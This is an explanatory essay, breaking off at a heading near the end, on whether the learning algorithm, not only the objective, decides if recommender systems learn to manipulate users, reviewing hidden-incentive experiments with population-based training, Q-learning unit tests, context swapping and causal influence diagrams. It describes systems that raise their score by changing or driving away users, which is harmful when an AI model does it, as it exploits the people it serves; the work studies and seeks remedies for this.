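# Whether the learning algorithm, and not only the objective, decides if an AI system learns to manipulate people

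## Objectives, learning algorithms and incentives to manipulate

A recommender system is software that chooses which articles, posts or videos a person sees. Social media companies build theirs with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to raise a score, usually based on audience behaviour such as clicks, replies, likes or minutes watched. Because what people see also changes them, a recommender can raise its score by changing its audience, and AI safety researchers have tried to work out when a system will learn to do that. Much of the worry is about the score, since "maximise clicks" rewards some ways of changing people. A narrower question is whether the learning algorithm, the procedure that adjusts the program, also affects whether the system learns to change people.

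Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, start from a news recommender whose score is its accuracy in predicting what users will click. It can raise that score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, and either way can produce the same score. Inflammatory stories might drive moderate readers away and leave an audience with narrower tastes. Seeing a fake story might also make it more credible to a reader, who then clicks on more like it. Krueger and colleagues call both effects auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's input data that its own outputs cause. They don't treat all such shift as bad, since a collision alarm that works well prevents the crashes it predicts. In the news case, they call changing the readers a form of cheating, because the developers wanted good predictions about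 the readers they already had.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes how X's For You timeline gathers some 1,700 candidate posts and ranks them with models that predict how the user will engage. A formula then adds up the predicted probabilities of a reply, a like and other actions, each multiplied by its own weight. In the weights that X published in August 2026, the weight of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026). These details don't show what the feed has learned to do to its users. Bekavac and Mayer sort the code into four tiers by how far an outsider can inspect it, and the components that decide the ranking are in the two that are hardest to inspect. Partly for that reason, research on learning algorithms and manipulation relies heavily on simulations and mathematical argument.

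### Objective, learner and policy

The objective is the performance measure that developers train a system on, such as accuracy or the number of clicks. The learning algorithm, or learner, is the procedure that changes the system's behaviour in response to data and scores, including any step that compares several trained copies and keeps the best. The learner produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation, such as "show this reader the football story". If a developer keeps the same objective but changes the learner, the resulting policy may be different.

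In supervised learning, the learner receives examples labelled with the right answer and adjusts the system to reduce its errors. The theory usually assumes that every example comes from one fixed distribution, so predictions can't affect later examples and the system gains nothing by influencing people. A live news feed breaks this assumption because its predictions decide what readers see, and those readers produce the later data.

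Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it right answers. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) apply this to a media platform in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. The state is the system's record of how its recent recommendations performed, such as the clicks in each category over the last hour and the last day. An action is an item or a bundle of items to recommend. The reward is some measure of engagement, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action.

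The user's opinions do not appear in that list. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's state is identical for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Opinions are part of the environment. They shape the clicks and the recommendations can shift them, but the system never observes them directly.

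How much a later click counts depends on the discount factor, usually written γ, a number from 0 to 1. The learner tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 1 a click next month is worth as much as a click today. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the learner myopic.

The discount factor γ can determine whether a recommender gains by manipulating a reader. One of the simulated readers in Kasirzadeh and Evans starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing article and 0.1 for a right-wing one, and each session has 30 recommendations. Articles from the opposing side harden the reader's existing leaning. Suppose (the figure is invented) that showing one right-wing article at the start raises the probability of a click on each of the 29 left-wing articles that follow by 0.02.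 The recommender loses 0.3 expected clicks on the first article and gains 0.58 later. With the same reader and the same reward for a click, the later gain outweighs the loss at γ = 1. At γ = 0.9 the gain is discounted to about 0.17, which is less than the loss, and at γ = 0 it counts for nothing.

Whether the discount factor, γ, belongs to the objective or to the learning algorithm is partly a matter of convention. Kasirzadeh and Evans list it with the reward as part of the problem that the system has to solve, while Krueger and colleagues treat it as a setting of the learner. The second usage fits practice better, because an engineer can change γ without changing the performance measure that the company reports. Some of the dispute over "objective or algorithm" is therefore a disagreement about where to draw the boundary between them.

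Many reinforcement learners work by estimating action values. The value of an action in a given state is the total discounted reward to expect from taking it and then carrying on well. Q-learning, a classic method, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

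Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the "max" is the highest current estimate among the actions a′ available in that state. The step size α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The middle term lets later clicks raise the estimates for earlier actions. In the example, the estimate for the right-wing article begins near 0.1, its immediate click rate, and rises as the algorithm learns that the states that follow it are more valuable. If γ is 0, the middle term drops out and the estimate reflects only immediate clicks.

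A learner can learn the value of showing a left-wing reader a right-wing article only by sometimes doing so, but an article with a 0.1 click rate looks like a poor choice. The learner therefore needs to explore, which means trying actions that its current estimates do not favour. A common method is to take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one on, say, a tenth of occasions.

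### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a system, such as a click-maximising recommender, can "have an incentive" to manipulate people. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance on the objective. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the trained system performs the behaviour.

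Krueger and colleagues built their experiments around the contrast between training that hides an incentive and training that may reveal it. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, their recommender has an incentive to drive away the difficult ones, because that would raise its accuracy. But if it is trained with a myopic learner whose updates carry no information about how recommendations change the mix of users, nothing in those updates favours driving anyone away, and longer training will not change that. An outer procedure that compares whole trained recommenders by their results may reveal the incentive, because those that happened to drive away difficult users score better.

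A system may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive. Working out which articles will drive away which users may be too hard for the model, or some other way of gaining accuracy may be much easier. Kasirzadeh and Evans faced a similar problem when they designed their simulation. They chose plain Q-learning, which provably converges on the best policy in their setting, over deep Q-learning, which industry prefers and which uses a neural network to estimate the values. Deep Q-learning might have settled on a decent, harmless policy even though a better one that altered the users was available. A harmless result would then have been weak evidence about what the learner could find with more training.

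That difficulty affects all the experimental work. A system may leave its users alone because the incentive to manipulate them is hidden from its learning algorithm, or because it was too weak or too briefly trained to exploit that incentive, and its behaviour looks the same either way. The difference matters a good deal to anyone planning to build a larger version.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a different pair of terms. They call user tampering "learnable" when influencing the user's opinions would increase the reward that the system accumulates. They say that the algorithm "exploits" tampering when its policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. "Exploits" is close to "pursued", and is defined by a clear counterfactual test. "Learnable", despite its name, mostly describes the reward and the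 environment, so it is closer to "present". They have no term for the middle step (whether this particular learner would ever find the behaviour), although any claim about learning algorithms has to be made at that step.

Hiding an incentive is weaker than forbidding a behaviour. A recommender with a hidden incentive may still change people's preferences by accident, and it has no incentive to preserve them. Krueger and colleagues think this is often desirable, since people should be able to change their minds after a good argument. They also warn that a hidden incentive still exists. In supervised learning, for example, a model would score better if it were fitted to the test questions, so developers keep the test set away from the learner. A later change to the pipeline could remove that protection.

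### Influence and manipulation

An AI system influences a person when its actions change that person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Influence is not always manipulation; a weather forecast influences many people without manipulating them. There is no agreed definition of which influence counts as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the literature and finds that existing definitions vary along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

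"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" uses "incentives" to mean whether training rewards the system for changing people. It notes that this depends on the whole training setup, not only the objective, because a language model may pick up manipulative habits by imitating its training text. Under the paper's definition, a system has intent when one can understand its behaviour as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't require a claim about the system's mind. This definition is meant to separate a systematic pattern from a fluke, such as a harmful recommendation that turns up once during random exploration.

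Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues favour an account in which a person who knows about the influence and assents to it has been persuaded, and one who knows but does not assent has been coerced. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes manipulation as influence in pursuit of a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead defines it as deliberately circumventing or degrading the target's capacity to reason.

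Harm is the axis that depends most openly on people's values. Making organ donation the default exploits inertia and greatly increases registrations, which many would call a benefit. Judging whether a recommender harmed someone requires comparing them with how they would otherwise have been, and the choice of baseline is contentious. Their earlier self is a bad baseline, because people change anyway, often for the better. Their "natural" drift without the recommender seems fairer, but it is unclear what counts as having no recommender, and the natural drift might be towards extremism. Some researchers avoid the problem by classing all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues find that too broad, since it would include a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more.

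The simulations measure little of this. Krueger and colleagues measure influence, by tracking how far the interests of each type of user move from where they began and how much the mix of users changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans record which articles the trained policy shows at each step and how much reward it collects, while the reader's polarisation follows a rule that they wrote into the environment. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) comes closer to measuring harm with its "safe shifts", a region within which changes in preference count as acceptable, but this region is a stand-in that the designer has to choose.

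Covertness does not apply, because a simulated reader has no awareness to evade. Intent is slightly easier to assess. The counterfactual test for "exploits" identifies policies that depend on the system's power over its users, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system adapting to a change in its influence could be evidence of intent. So when a paper in this literature reports that an algorithm "learned to manipulate", it is safest to conclude only that the algorithm learned to shift simulated preferences, or the simulated user base, in a way that raised its score.

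Studies on live platforms would not necessarily do better than simulations. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that once a system learns repeatedly from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed by themselves, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit the objective. In a simulation, researchers can at least turn off the system's influence on users and run the training again.

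### Causal influence diagrams

Researchers who want to find a bad incentive before training anything often draw a causal influence diagram. This is a graph whose arrows stand for cause and effect and never form a loop. It has decision nodes, where the system acts; utility nodes, which hold what the system is supposed to maximise; and ordinary nodes for everything else. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a recommender as one of their examples, and the core of it fits in three nodes:

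```
              ┌──► user's opinion ──┐
posts shown ──┤                     ├──► clicks
              └─────────────────────┘
```

"Posts shown" is the decision and "clicks" is the utility. The designers intended the lower route, in which people click on posts that already suit them. In the upper route, the posts change the user's opinion, which changes what the user clicks on.

To find out whether the upper route matters, Everitt and colleagues compare the expected number of clicks under the system's policy with the expected number if the posts stayed the same but the user held the opinion that some different post would have produced. The system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion if, for every optimal policy, the two numbers differ for some choice of that different post. Changing the opinion is then a means to clicks. They prove that a diagram with a single decision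 allows such an incentive on a node exactly when a directed path leads from the decision, through that node, to a utility node. The diagram here has such a path through the user's opinion, so it allows the incentive. The path does not show how strong the incentive is.

The diagram also suggests a change to the objective. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then earn no reward, so the diagram would no longer have a path to reward through those opinions. This would protect users whichever learning algorithm was used. Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that it is practical, because someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old preferences.

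Such a diagram shows the incentive of an optimal policy, one that already collects every available gain, but a given learner may never reach that policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans count it as an advantage that the diagrams abstract from the details of particular algorithms, since a single analysis then covers many systems. If those details decide whether an incentive is revealed, the abstraction omits something important. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, however, that different algorithms and training paradigms can lead to different diagrams. For a myopic learner, one might draw only the next click as utility, but the analyst would then have to know in advance which consequences the learner will credit.

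### Three strengths of the claim

"The learning algorithm matters" can mean several things, and evidence for a modest version often gets quoted in support of a bolder one.

The modest version of the claim is that sometimes, when two learners train on the same objective in the same environment, only one learns to influence people. Krueger and colleagues conclude something similar, writing that the choice of algorithm "plays an important role in specification, independently of the choice of performance metric". A single clean demonstration would establish the modest version, but it might not tell us anything about systems that people use.

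A stronger version of the claim is that the difference between learning algorithms survives unlimited training. Krueger and colleagues build this into their definition of a hidden incentive, under which the learner would not acquire the behaviour above chance levels even with infinite capacity and experience. The definition excludes cases where the better-behaved learner is merely slow and would find the same tricks with a larger network and more data. No experiment runs that long, so the case has to rest on an argument about what the update rule converges to, with experiments as a check. Such an argument looks easy for a single learner with γ = 0, though even there the way the learner collects its data can undermine the argument. It is much harder to make for a company's whole pipeline. Carroll and colleagues point out that engineers who train only on short-term metrics also retrain and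 retune their systems according to results, and that this outer loop might push the systems towards long-term strategies that nobody wrote into the training itself.

Krueger and colleagues call performance metrics incomplete specifications, but they don't claim that the algorithm matters more than the objective. Their view is compatible with the metric having most of the influence. It is also unclear how to test which matters more, because the two factors depend on each other. If no change in users could raise the score, there is no incentive to change them, and the choice of algorithm can only affect what happens by accident. If the score does reward such changes, a single setting, such as the discount factor γ, can decide whether the learner credits its actions for them. Whichever factor a researcher varied more would therefore appear to matter more.

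## Selection among learners: the experiments with population-based training

Krueger and colleagues tested whether the learning algorithm matters by holding the objective fixed and changing only the training procedure. They started with learners whose updates use only the immediate score, then added a step that compares several such learners on the same performance measure used in training and copies the best. In their tests, adding this step was often enough to turn a system that ignored a chance to change its own future inputs into one that took it.

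### How population-based training works

A neural network's performance depends on settings that ordinary training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network. Engineers call these settings hyperparameters and often choose them by trial and error. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed a way to search for good settings while the networks are still training:

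1. Start a population of learners with different settings and different random weights (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts).
2. Train each learner in the ordinary way for an interval of T steps.
3. Score them all. Each learner in the worst 20% discards its weights and settings and copies those of a learner in the best 20%.
4. Change the settings at random, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2.
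5. Return to step 2.

With 20 learners, four are replaced in every round. Jaderberg and colleagues change the settings only of learners that have just copied another, while Krueger and colleagues change the settings of all learners. The ordinary training in step 2 is the inner loop, and the selection and random changes are the outer loop.

Engineers have good reasons to use population-based training that are unrelated to influencing people. Jaderberg and colleagues compared it with training the same number of learners on random settings without copying. On four Atari games, it raised the final score from 147% to 181% of human performance. Their game-playing populations had between 10 and 80 members, with one to ten million game steps between selections.

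The outer loop copies weights as well as settings, which matters for the question of influence because weights determine behaviour. If one recommender happens to have a habit that makes its audience easier to predict, that habit can spread through the population even though no update in the inner loop favoured it. In experiments by Jaderberg and colleagues, good strategies that some agents had found by chance while exploring spread to the rest in this way. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, found that selection could greatly improve performance even when they tuned no settings.

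### A prediction test

Krueger and colleagues wanted tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. They borrowed the term "unit test" from software engineering, where it means a small check of one component.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step, with no input to go on. Both numbers average zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1, but the variance of y₁ depends on a hidden switch: it is σ² when the switch is on and zero when it is off. The switch will be off at the next step if the learner's current prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, and on otherwise. (The paper's introduction has the two targets the other way round, but the formal definition and the results follow this version.)

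The score is the squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for both numbers. Predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ instead raises the expected squared error on y₂ from 1 to about 1.25, but it removes σ² from the expected error on y₁ at the next step. A learner that does this at every step has a lower average error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. A news recommender is in roughly the same position if it can show a reader a worse article today to make that reader more predictable tomorrow.

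The inner loop uses stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of slightly adjusting a model's parameters after each example to reduce its error. Here each adjustment moves the predictions towards the latest numbers, which average zero, and does not account for the switch. The learners passed the test without selection, but when population-based training ranked them by their error on the last step of each interval, large populations often failed by predicting values above 0.5 for y₂.

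The outer loop never measures the total error over an interval. It doesn't need to, because a learner that habitually predicts above 0.5 will have turned off the switch by the last step.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. The second test uses a version in which a single agent plays each round against its own previous move. The rewards are:

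| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so the training is supposed to ignore the next round, and the intended behaviour is defection. They count a learner as failing if it cooperates more often than it defects, because an agent that cooperates gives up reward now to put itself in a better position later.

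The policy is a single number, the probability of defecting, and the agent can't see its previous move. The inner loop is REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely when a higher reward follows it. Defecting earns more in each round whatever the previous move was, so on average every update makes defection more likely. The stronger version of the claim needs an argument like this, which shows that plain REINFORCE with γ = 0 would keep the incentive to cooperate hidden however long it ran.

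Agents trained with plain REINFORCE almost never cooperated for long. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and ranked the agents by their reward in the last round of each interval. Large populations with short intervals often ended up mostly cooperating, even though the rewards, the game and the inner loop's discount factor had not changed.

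Krueger and colleagues had expected both patterns. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual agent that cooperates often and earns more as a result, and a shorter interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy that agent before the inner loop trains it to defect. An agent that cooperates with constant probability c earns an average of (c − 1)/2 per round, which rises with c. Selection on reward therefore tends to favour cooperators, even though each agent's own updates push it towards defection.

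### Why cooperation survives when T is 1

Agents cooperated even when T was 1, with a selection after every round, so the outer loop's longer time horizon can't fully explain the cooperation. That explanation could apply only when several rounds pass between selections, which gives an agent time to benefit from its own cooperation before the outer loop evaluates it.

Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents, leaving out the inner loop. At first all five cooperate, each in its own copy of the game, and each earns 0. Then agent 1 switches to defection. It earns 1/2, the highest reward in the population, and the outer loop copies it over one of the others, say agent 2. In the next round agent 2 defects for the first time and earns 1/2, while agent 1 now plays against its own earlier defection and earns −1/2. Agent 1 has the lowest reward, so the outer loop copies agent 2 over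 it, which changes nothing because both already defect.

Krueger and colleagues stop there and write that the cycle repeats, but by the reward table the defectors then do worse than the cooperators. In the third round both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so a cooperator replaces one of the defectors, and two rounds later the other is replaced in the same way. Defection brings a gain only to an agent that has just been cooperating, so it dies out soon after it spreads.

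The example explains how selection can keep a population cooperative, but not how it became cooperative. Among defectors, a lone agent that switches to cooperation earns −1 in its first round, the worst possible reward, and would be eliminated after one selection. The actual populations, however, begin with random policies, so their agents have varied leanings. An agent that leans towards cooperation has probably just cooperated and is therefore in the better row of the table. Selection can pick up that correlation from a single round's reward.

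Krueger and colleagues therefore suspected that population-based training reveals the incentive in at least two ways, by optimising over a longer period and by exploiting the correlation between an agent's policy and its situation. They looked for an algorithm that would fail even though it did only one of these.

An experiment to test the longer period replaced selection with a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop, which adjusted the agents' parameters to raise the total reward over the last T rounds. The agents also cooperated under this outer loop, but only when T was greater than 1. This roughly matches the reward table. In a window of T rounds, every cooperative move lowers the total reward by 1/2, and every one except the last also raises it by 1. Raising the probability of cooperation therefore changes the total reward in proportion to T/2 − 1, which is negative for T = 1, zero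 for T = 2 and positive for larger T.

This control shows that copying whole agents isn't essential. When an inner loop with a discount factor of 0 runs inside an outer loop that adds up later rewards, the combined learner is no longer myopic.

### Myopic Q-learning and the correlation mechanism

To test correlation by itself, Krueger and colleagues removed the outer loop and used Q-learning with γ = 0. The agent estimated the value of each action as the average of the rewards that had followed it so far, and explored in 10% of rounds. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs.

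The reason lies in which rounds go into each average. Let p be the share of the agent's cooperative moves that it made just after cooperating, and q the share of its defections that it made just after cooperating. A cooperative move earns 0 after cooperation and −1 after defection. A defection earns 1/2 after cooperation and −1/2 after defection. The averages are therefore

Q(C) = p · 0 + (1 − p) · (−1) = p − 1

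Q(D) = q · ½ + (1 − q) · (−½) = q − ½

If the previous move had no connection with the current one, p and q would be equal and defection would look better by 1/2. But the agent tends to repeat its previous move, so most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation, and in a long run of defections, most follow another defection. Cooperation looks better whenever p − q is greater than 1/2.

Krueger and colleagues report that both estimates were around −0.07 in the failed runs. That implies p ≈ 0.93 and q ≈ 0.43, a difference of exactly 1/2, so these agents were at the boundary. We can also use these figures to predict how often such an agent cooperates. If c is the share of moves that are cooperation, the share of moves that follow cooperation must also be c, since it is the same sequence shifted by one round. Then c = cp + (1 − c)q, which gives c = 0.86, within the 80 to 90% reported for the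 failed runs.

The process should also settle at the boundary. While the agent is cooperating steadily, its occasional random defections earn 1/2, which raises its estimate for defection. Once that estimate exceeds the estimate for cooperation, the agent defects regularly, earns −1/2 each time after the first, and the estimate for defection falls again. In the runs that passed, the estimates were about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting, so p and q were both close to zero and the agent had hardly any experience of what follows cooperation.

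Q-learning failed the test only from a special starting point. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, with its reward of −1/2, and set the state before its first move to cooperation. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. Cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but they haven't proved that it lasts forever. The control is good evidence that a learner with γ = 0 can act as if later rewards counted, but weak evidence that this would happen often.

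A related effect occurs without artificial memory. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found that two separate Q-learners playing a prisoner's dilemma often cooperated much of the time, although defecting was always better for each of them. Each learner updates only the value of the action it has just taken, so its estimate for the other action becomes outdated. During a spell of joint defection, both learners still have a high estimate for cooperation, left over from when they were both cooperating. They return to it at nearly the same moment, so they rarely experience the low reward for cooperating alone.

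Those simulations used γ = 0.9, but Banchio and Mantegazza show the same effect at γ = 0 in a model of two firms setting prices, where it keeps prices above the competitive level. Their proof for the prisoner's dilemma assumes that both learners start with the same estimates. They also show that a learner learns the dominant action if it updates its estimates for all actions after each round, using the reward that each would have earned. In Krueger and colleagues' game, this would make p and q equal, and defection would always be ahead by 1/2.

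REINFORCE is a useful comparison because both learners had the same reward, the same γ of 0 and no outer loop, yet one always defected and the other sometimes didn't. No one could have predicted that difference from those facts alone.

### The news simulation

To study behavior closer to manipulating readers than cooperating with one's past self, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, and loyal types arrive more often. The recommender, a small neural network that knows the user's type, chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The user type's loyalty then changes in proportion to its interest in the top article. Its interest in that type of article also rises, and its other interests fall to compensate.

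The network trained only to predict the current click. In one condition, 20 networks trained separately, each with its own copy of the users. In the other, an outer loop compared the networks every 10 steps and replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate, without changing any settings. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of each condition with matching random seeds.

Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of visitors and their interests change sooner, and by the end those interests had moved further from where they began. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues ran the simulation long enough to reach that point, to check that selection did more than speed up a change that would have happened anyway.

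A more accurate recommender might change its users more simply because it is better at finding articles they like, since the top article in this simulation always increases interest in its topic. Krueger and colleagues therefore also plotted the amount of change against accuracy. For the same accuracy, selection was associated with less change than ordinary training below about 60% and more change above it. They take this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive that selection had revealed.

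That comparison is better than a plain before-and-after, but it isn't conclusive, because accuracy depends partly on how the users have changed. An audience of one type is easier to predict than a mixed one, so two recommenders with equal accuracy may have reached it at different stages of training and with quite different audiences. The pattern above 60% is consistent with selection having spread behavior that shapes the audience, but it could also partly reflect how copying a network into a different audience affects its later training.

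The simulated users also change according to programmed rules, whatever the recommender is trying to predict. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that selection can increase the rate or extent of the change. Even that result depends on the settings they chose. It held as long as the user types started out about equally common and loyalty was set to change at a higher rate than interests.

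### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, called context swapping, that does not change the objective. With as many copies of the environment as learners, each learner takes one step in a copy and then moves to the next, which another learner has just left. A learner that sacrifices reward to improve its environment moves on before it can benefit, and another learner benefits instead. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

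This rotation changes the outcome of the five-agent example. Agent 1 defects and earns 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over agent 2, as before. The two defectors then move into copies of the environment where the last move was cooperation, and both earn 1/2. Agent 5, a cooperator, moves into the copy that agent 1 has just left and earns −1, so the outer loop replaces it with a defector. After six rounds all five agents defect, which is the intended behaviour.

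In both unit tests, context swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. In a population of 10 with T = 1, though, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also worked on Q-learning, where none of the 30 runs ended in mostly cooperative behaviour. Swapping breaks the link between an agent's current move and the last move made in its environment. That link had made cooperation look rewarding.

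Context swapping didn't work in the news simulation. Combined with selection, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies of the simulation becoming different from one another. One copy may end up with readers who mostly like sport and another with readers who mostly like politics, so the best recommendation in one is wrong in the next. This problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best immediate move in every copy.

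This failure weakens the case for the unit tests as well as for the remedy. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an algorithm that fails the tests is prone to reveal the same kind of incentive elsewhere. Population-based training fits that suggestion, since it failed the tests and increased the changes in the news simulation, but it is only one algorithm. With context swapping, it did well in the tests and still changed the simulated readers about as much as it had without swapping. A company could reasonably treat a failed test as a warning, but it would learn little about a live service from a pass.

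As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments, either in their original form or with a realistic recommender. This matters more for the news simulation, where the conclusion depends on measured differences between groups of runs, than for the two toy tests, which are simple enough that much of the result follows from the reward table.

### A/B tests and automated tuning as outer loops

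Companies also select among recommenders. According to Rohde (2024), in *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, engineers usually build a candidate by using stored data to optimise a rough proxy for performance. They then judge it with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. If the company launches the winner and builds the next candidate from it, the process works in basically the same way as population-based training, with a population of perhaps two or three. Carroll and colleagues cite the experiments with population-based training in support of their conjecture that this kind of repeated selection could favour manipulation.

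Rohde notes that a well-designed A/B test discourages multiple accounts or tracks each person across devices, since its conclusions depend on knowing which version each person received. Each version therefore keeps its own users for the length of the test, which makes the comparison closer. This is good statistical practice, but it is the opposite of context swapping. If a version made people more habitual or easier to predict in the first week, it would get the extra clicks in the second.

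How much of this an A/B test can detect depends on how long it runs. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a service whose users differ in type and can leave. In that model, better recommendations and user growth go together in the long run. But a test of a new algorithm starts with the mix of users the old algorithm left, so its measurements of recommendation quality and departures can contradict each other. A version that would slowly drive away the less predictable users does not score higher for doing so if the test ends before they leave.

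This seems to conflict with the finding that *short* intervals led to more failures, as does research on tuning. Doulazmi and colleagues argue that the interval sets the time horizon over which population-based training optimizes, and that selecting too often favours quick gains. For instance, lowering the learning rate often improves results immediately but makes it harder for the network to reach a better solution later. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes the same weakness.

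The two findings are compatible, because the benefit of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma arrives after one round. Nearly any interval between selection steps is long enough to include it, and shortening the interval mostly adds rounds of selection. Changing a person's interests, however, probably takes weeks or months, and a selection step that comes too early would reward only the first signs of change. Frequent selection could therefore be safer on a real platform, at least against slow influence. No one seems to have tested this, though the news simulation would be a natural place to start.

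The clearest deployed example of the two-loop arrangement is at YouTube. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes agents, built on large language models, that propose changes to the reinforcement-learning model that ranks videos on the watch page. A fast loop screens the proposals offline, and a slow loop runs A/B tests on those that pass, using the company's main business metrics. The paper compares the results with all launches on the watch page over the previous six months. On the metric for YouTube as a whole, the agents' average improvement was larger than that of 64% of the hand-designed launches.

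Other systems automate different amounts of the process. The agents in *MLE Agents* (2026) improved a search-ranking model and raised search volume by 0.23%, partly with design ideas the team had never tried. People kept control of the objective, the final review and the live experiments. *CORAL* (2026) goes further by letting an agent intervene repeatedly in a recommender, observe the effects and adapt its next action.

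These systems show that outer loops exist in real recommenders and that companies can now generate candidates for them much faster than engineers could by hand. In the unit tests, more candidates made failure more likely. The systems do not show that such a loop has taught a recommender to manipulate anyone, because a rise in search volume or in a business metric could come from better recommendations or from changes in the users.

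Even a clear case of manipulation at YouTube would be hard to attribute to the learning algorithm alone. In the unit tests, the inner and outer loops used the same performance measure, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the learner. YouTube's fast loop searches for candidates that reduce a training error or correlate well with key signals, while its slow loop uses business metrics, which *RecHarness* (2026) describes as delayed. Adding the slow loop therefore changes the objective as well as the learner. To separate the two, the company would have to run the same selection process with the training objective as its test metric and measure the effect on users.

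## On-policy, off-policy and whole-policy updates

Population-based training can reveal an incentive because it adds a second loop around the learner, but single-loop learners also differ. Two of them may settle on different policies, even with the same rewards and discount factor, because their update rules treat the next action differently. One rule assumes the system will take the best next action, while another uses the action it actually takes.

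### Three update rules

Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Sarsa, whose name lists what each update needs (state, action, reward, state, action), uses

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa's update is the same as Q-learning's, but without the "max". In Sarsa, a′ is the action the system takes next, even if it is a poor one. The two rules would be identical for a recommender that always showed the item with the highest estimate. But a recommender that explores will sometimes follow a good article with a random one. If readers tend to close the app when they see the random article, both rules lower its estimate, but only Sarsa also lowers the estimate for the good article.

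The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes the target policy, which the learner is trying to improve, from the behaviour policy, which produces the data. On-policy methods such as Sarsa use one policy for both. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of the best policy while following one that explores. An off-policy learner can also use data from other sources, such as human demonstrators or, in principle, the logs of an older recommender. The textbook describes on-policy methods as generally simpler and more reliable.

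Evolution strategies create many slightly altered versions of a policy, run each one for whole episodes, add up its reward, and move the policy towards the versions with the highest totals. They don't estimate the value of individual actions, and they need no record of states or of which action led to which reward. If a policy gets more reward in its second week because it changed its users in the first, the extra reward counts in full. Evolution strategies resemble the outer loop of population-based training in this respect. They are also on-policy, since they evaluate a policy by running it.

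### A constructed example

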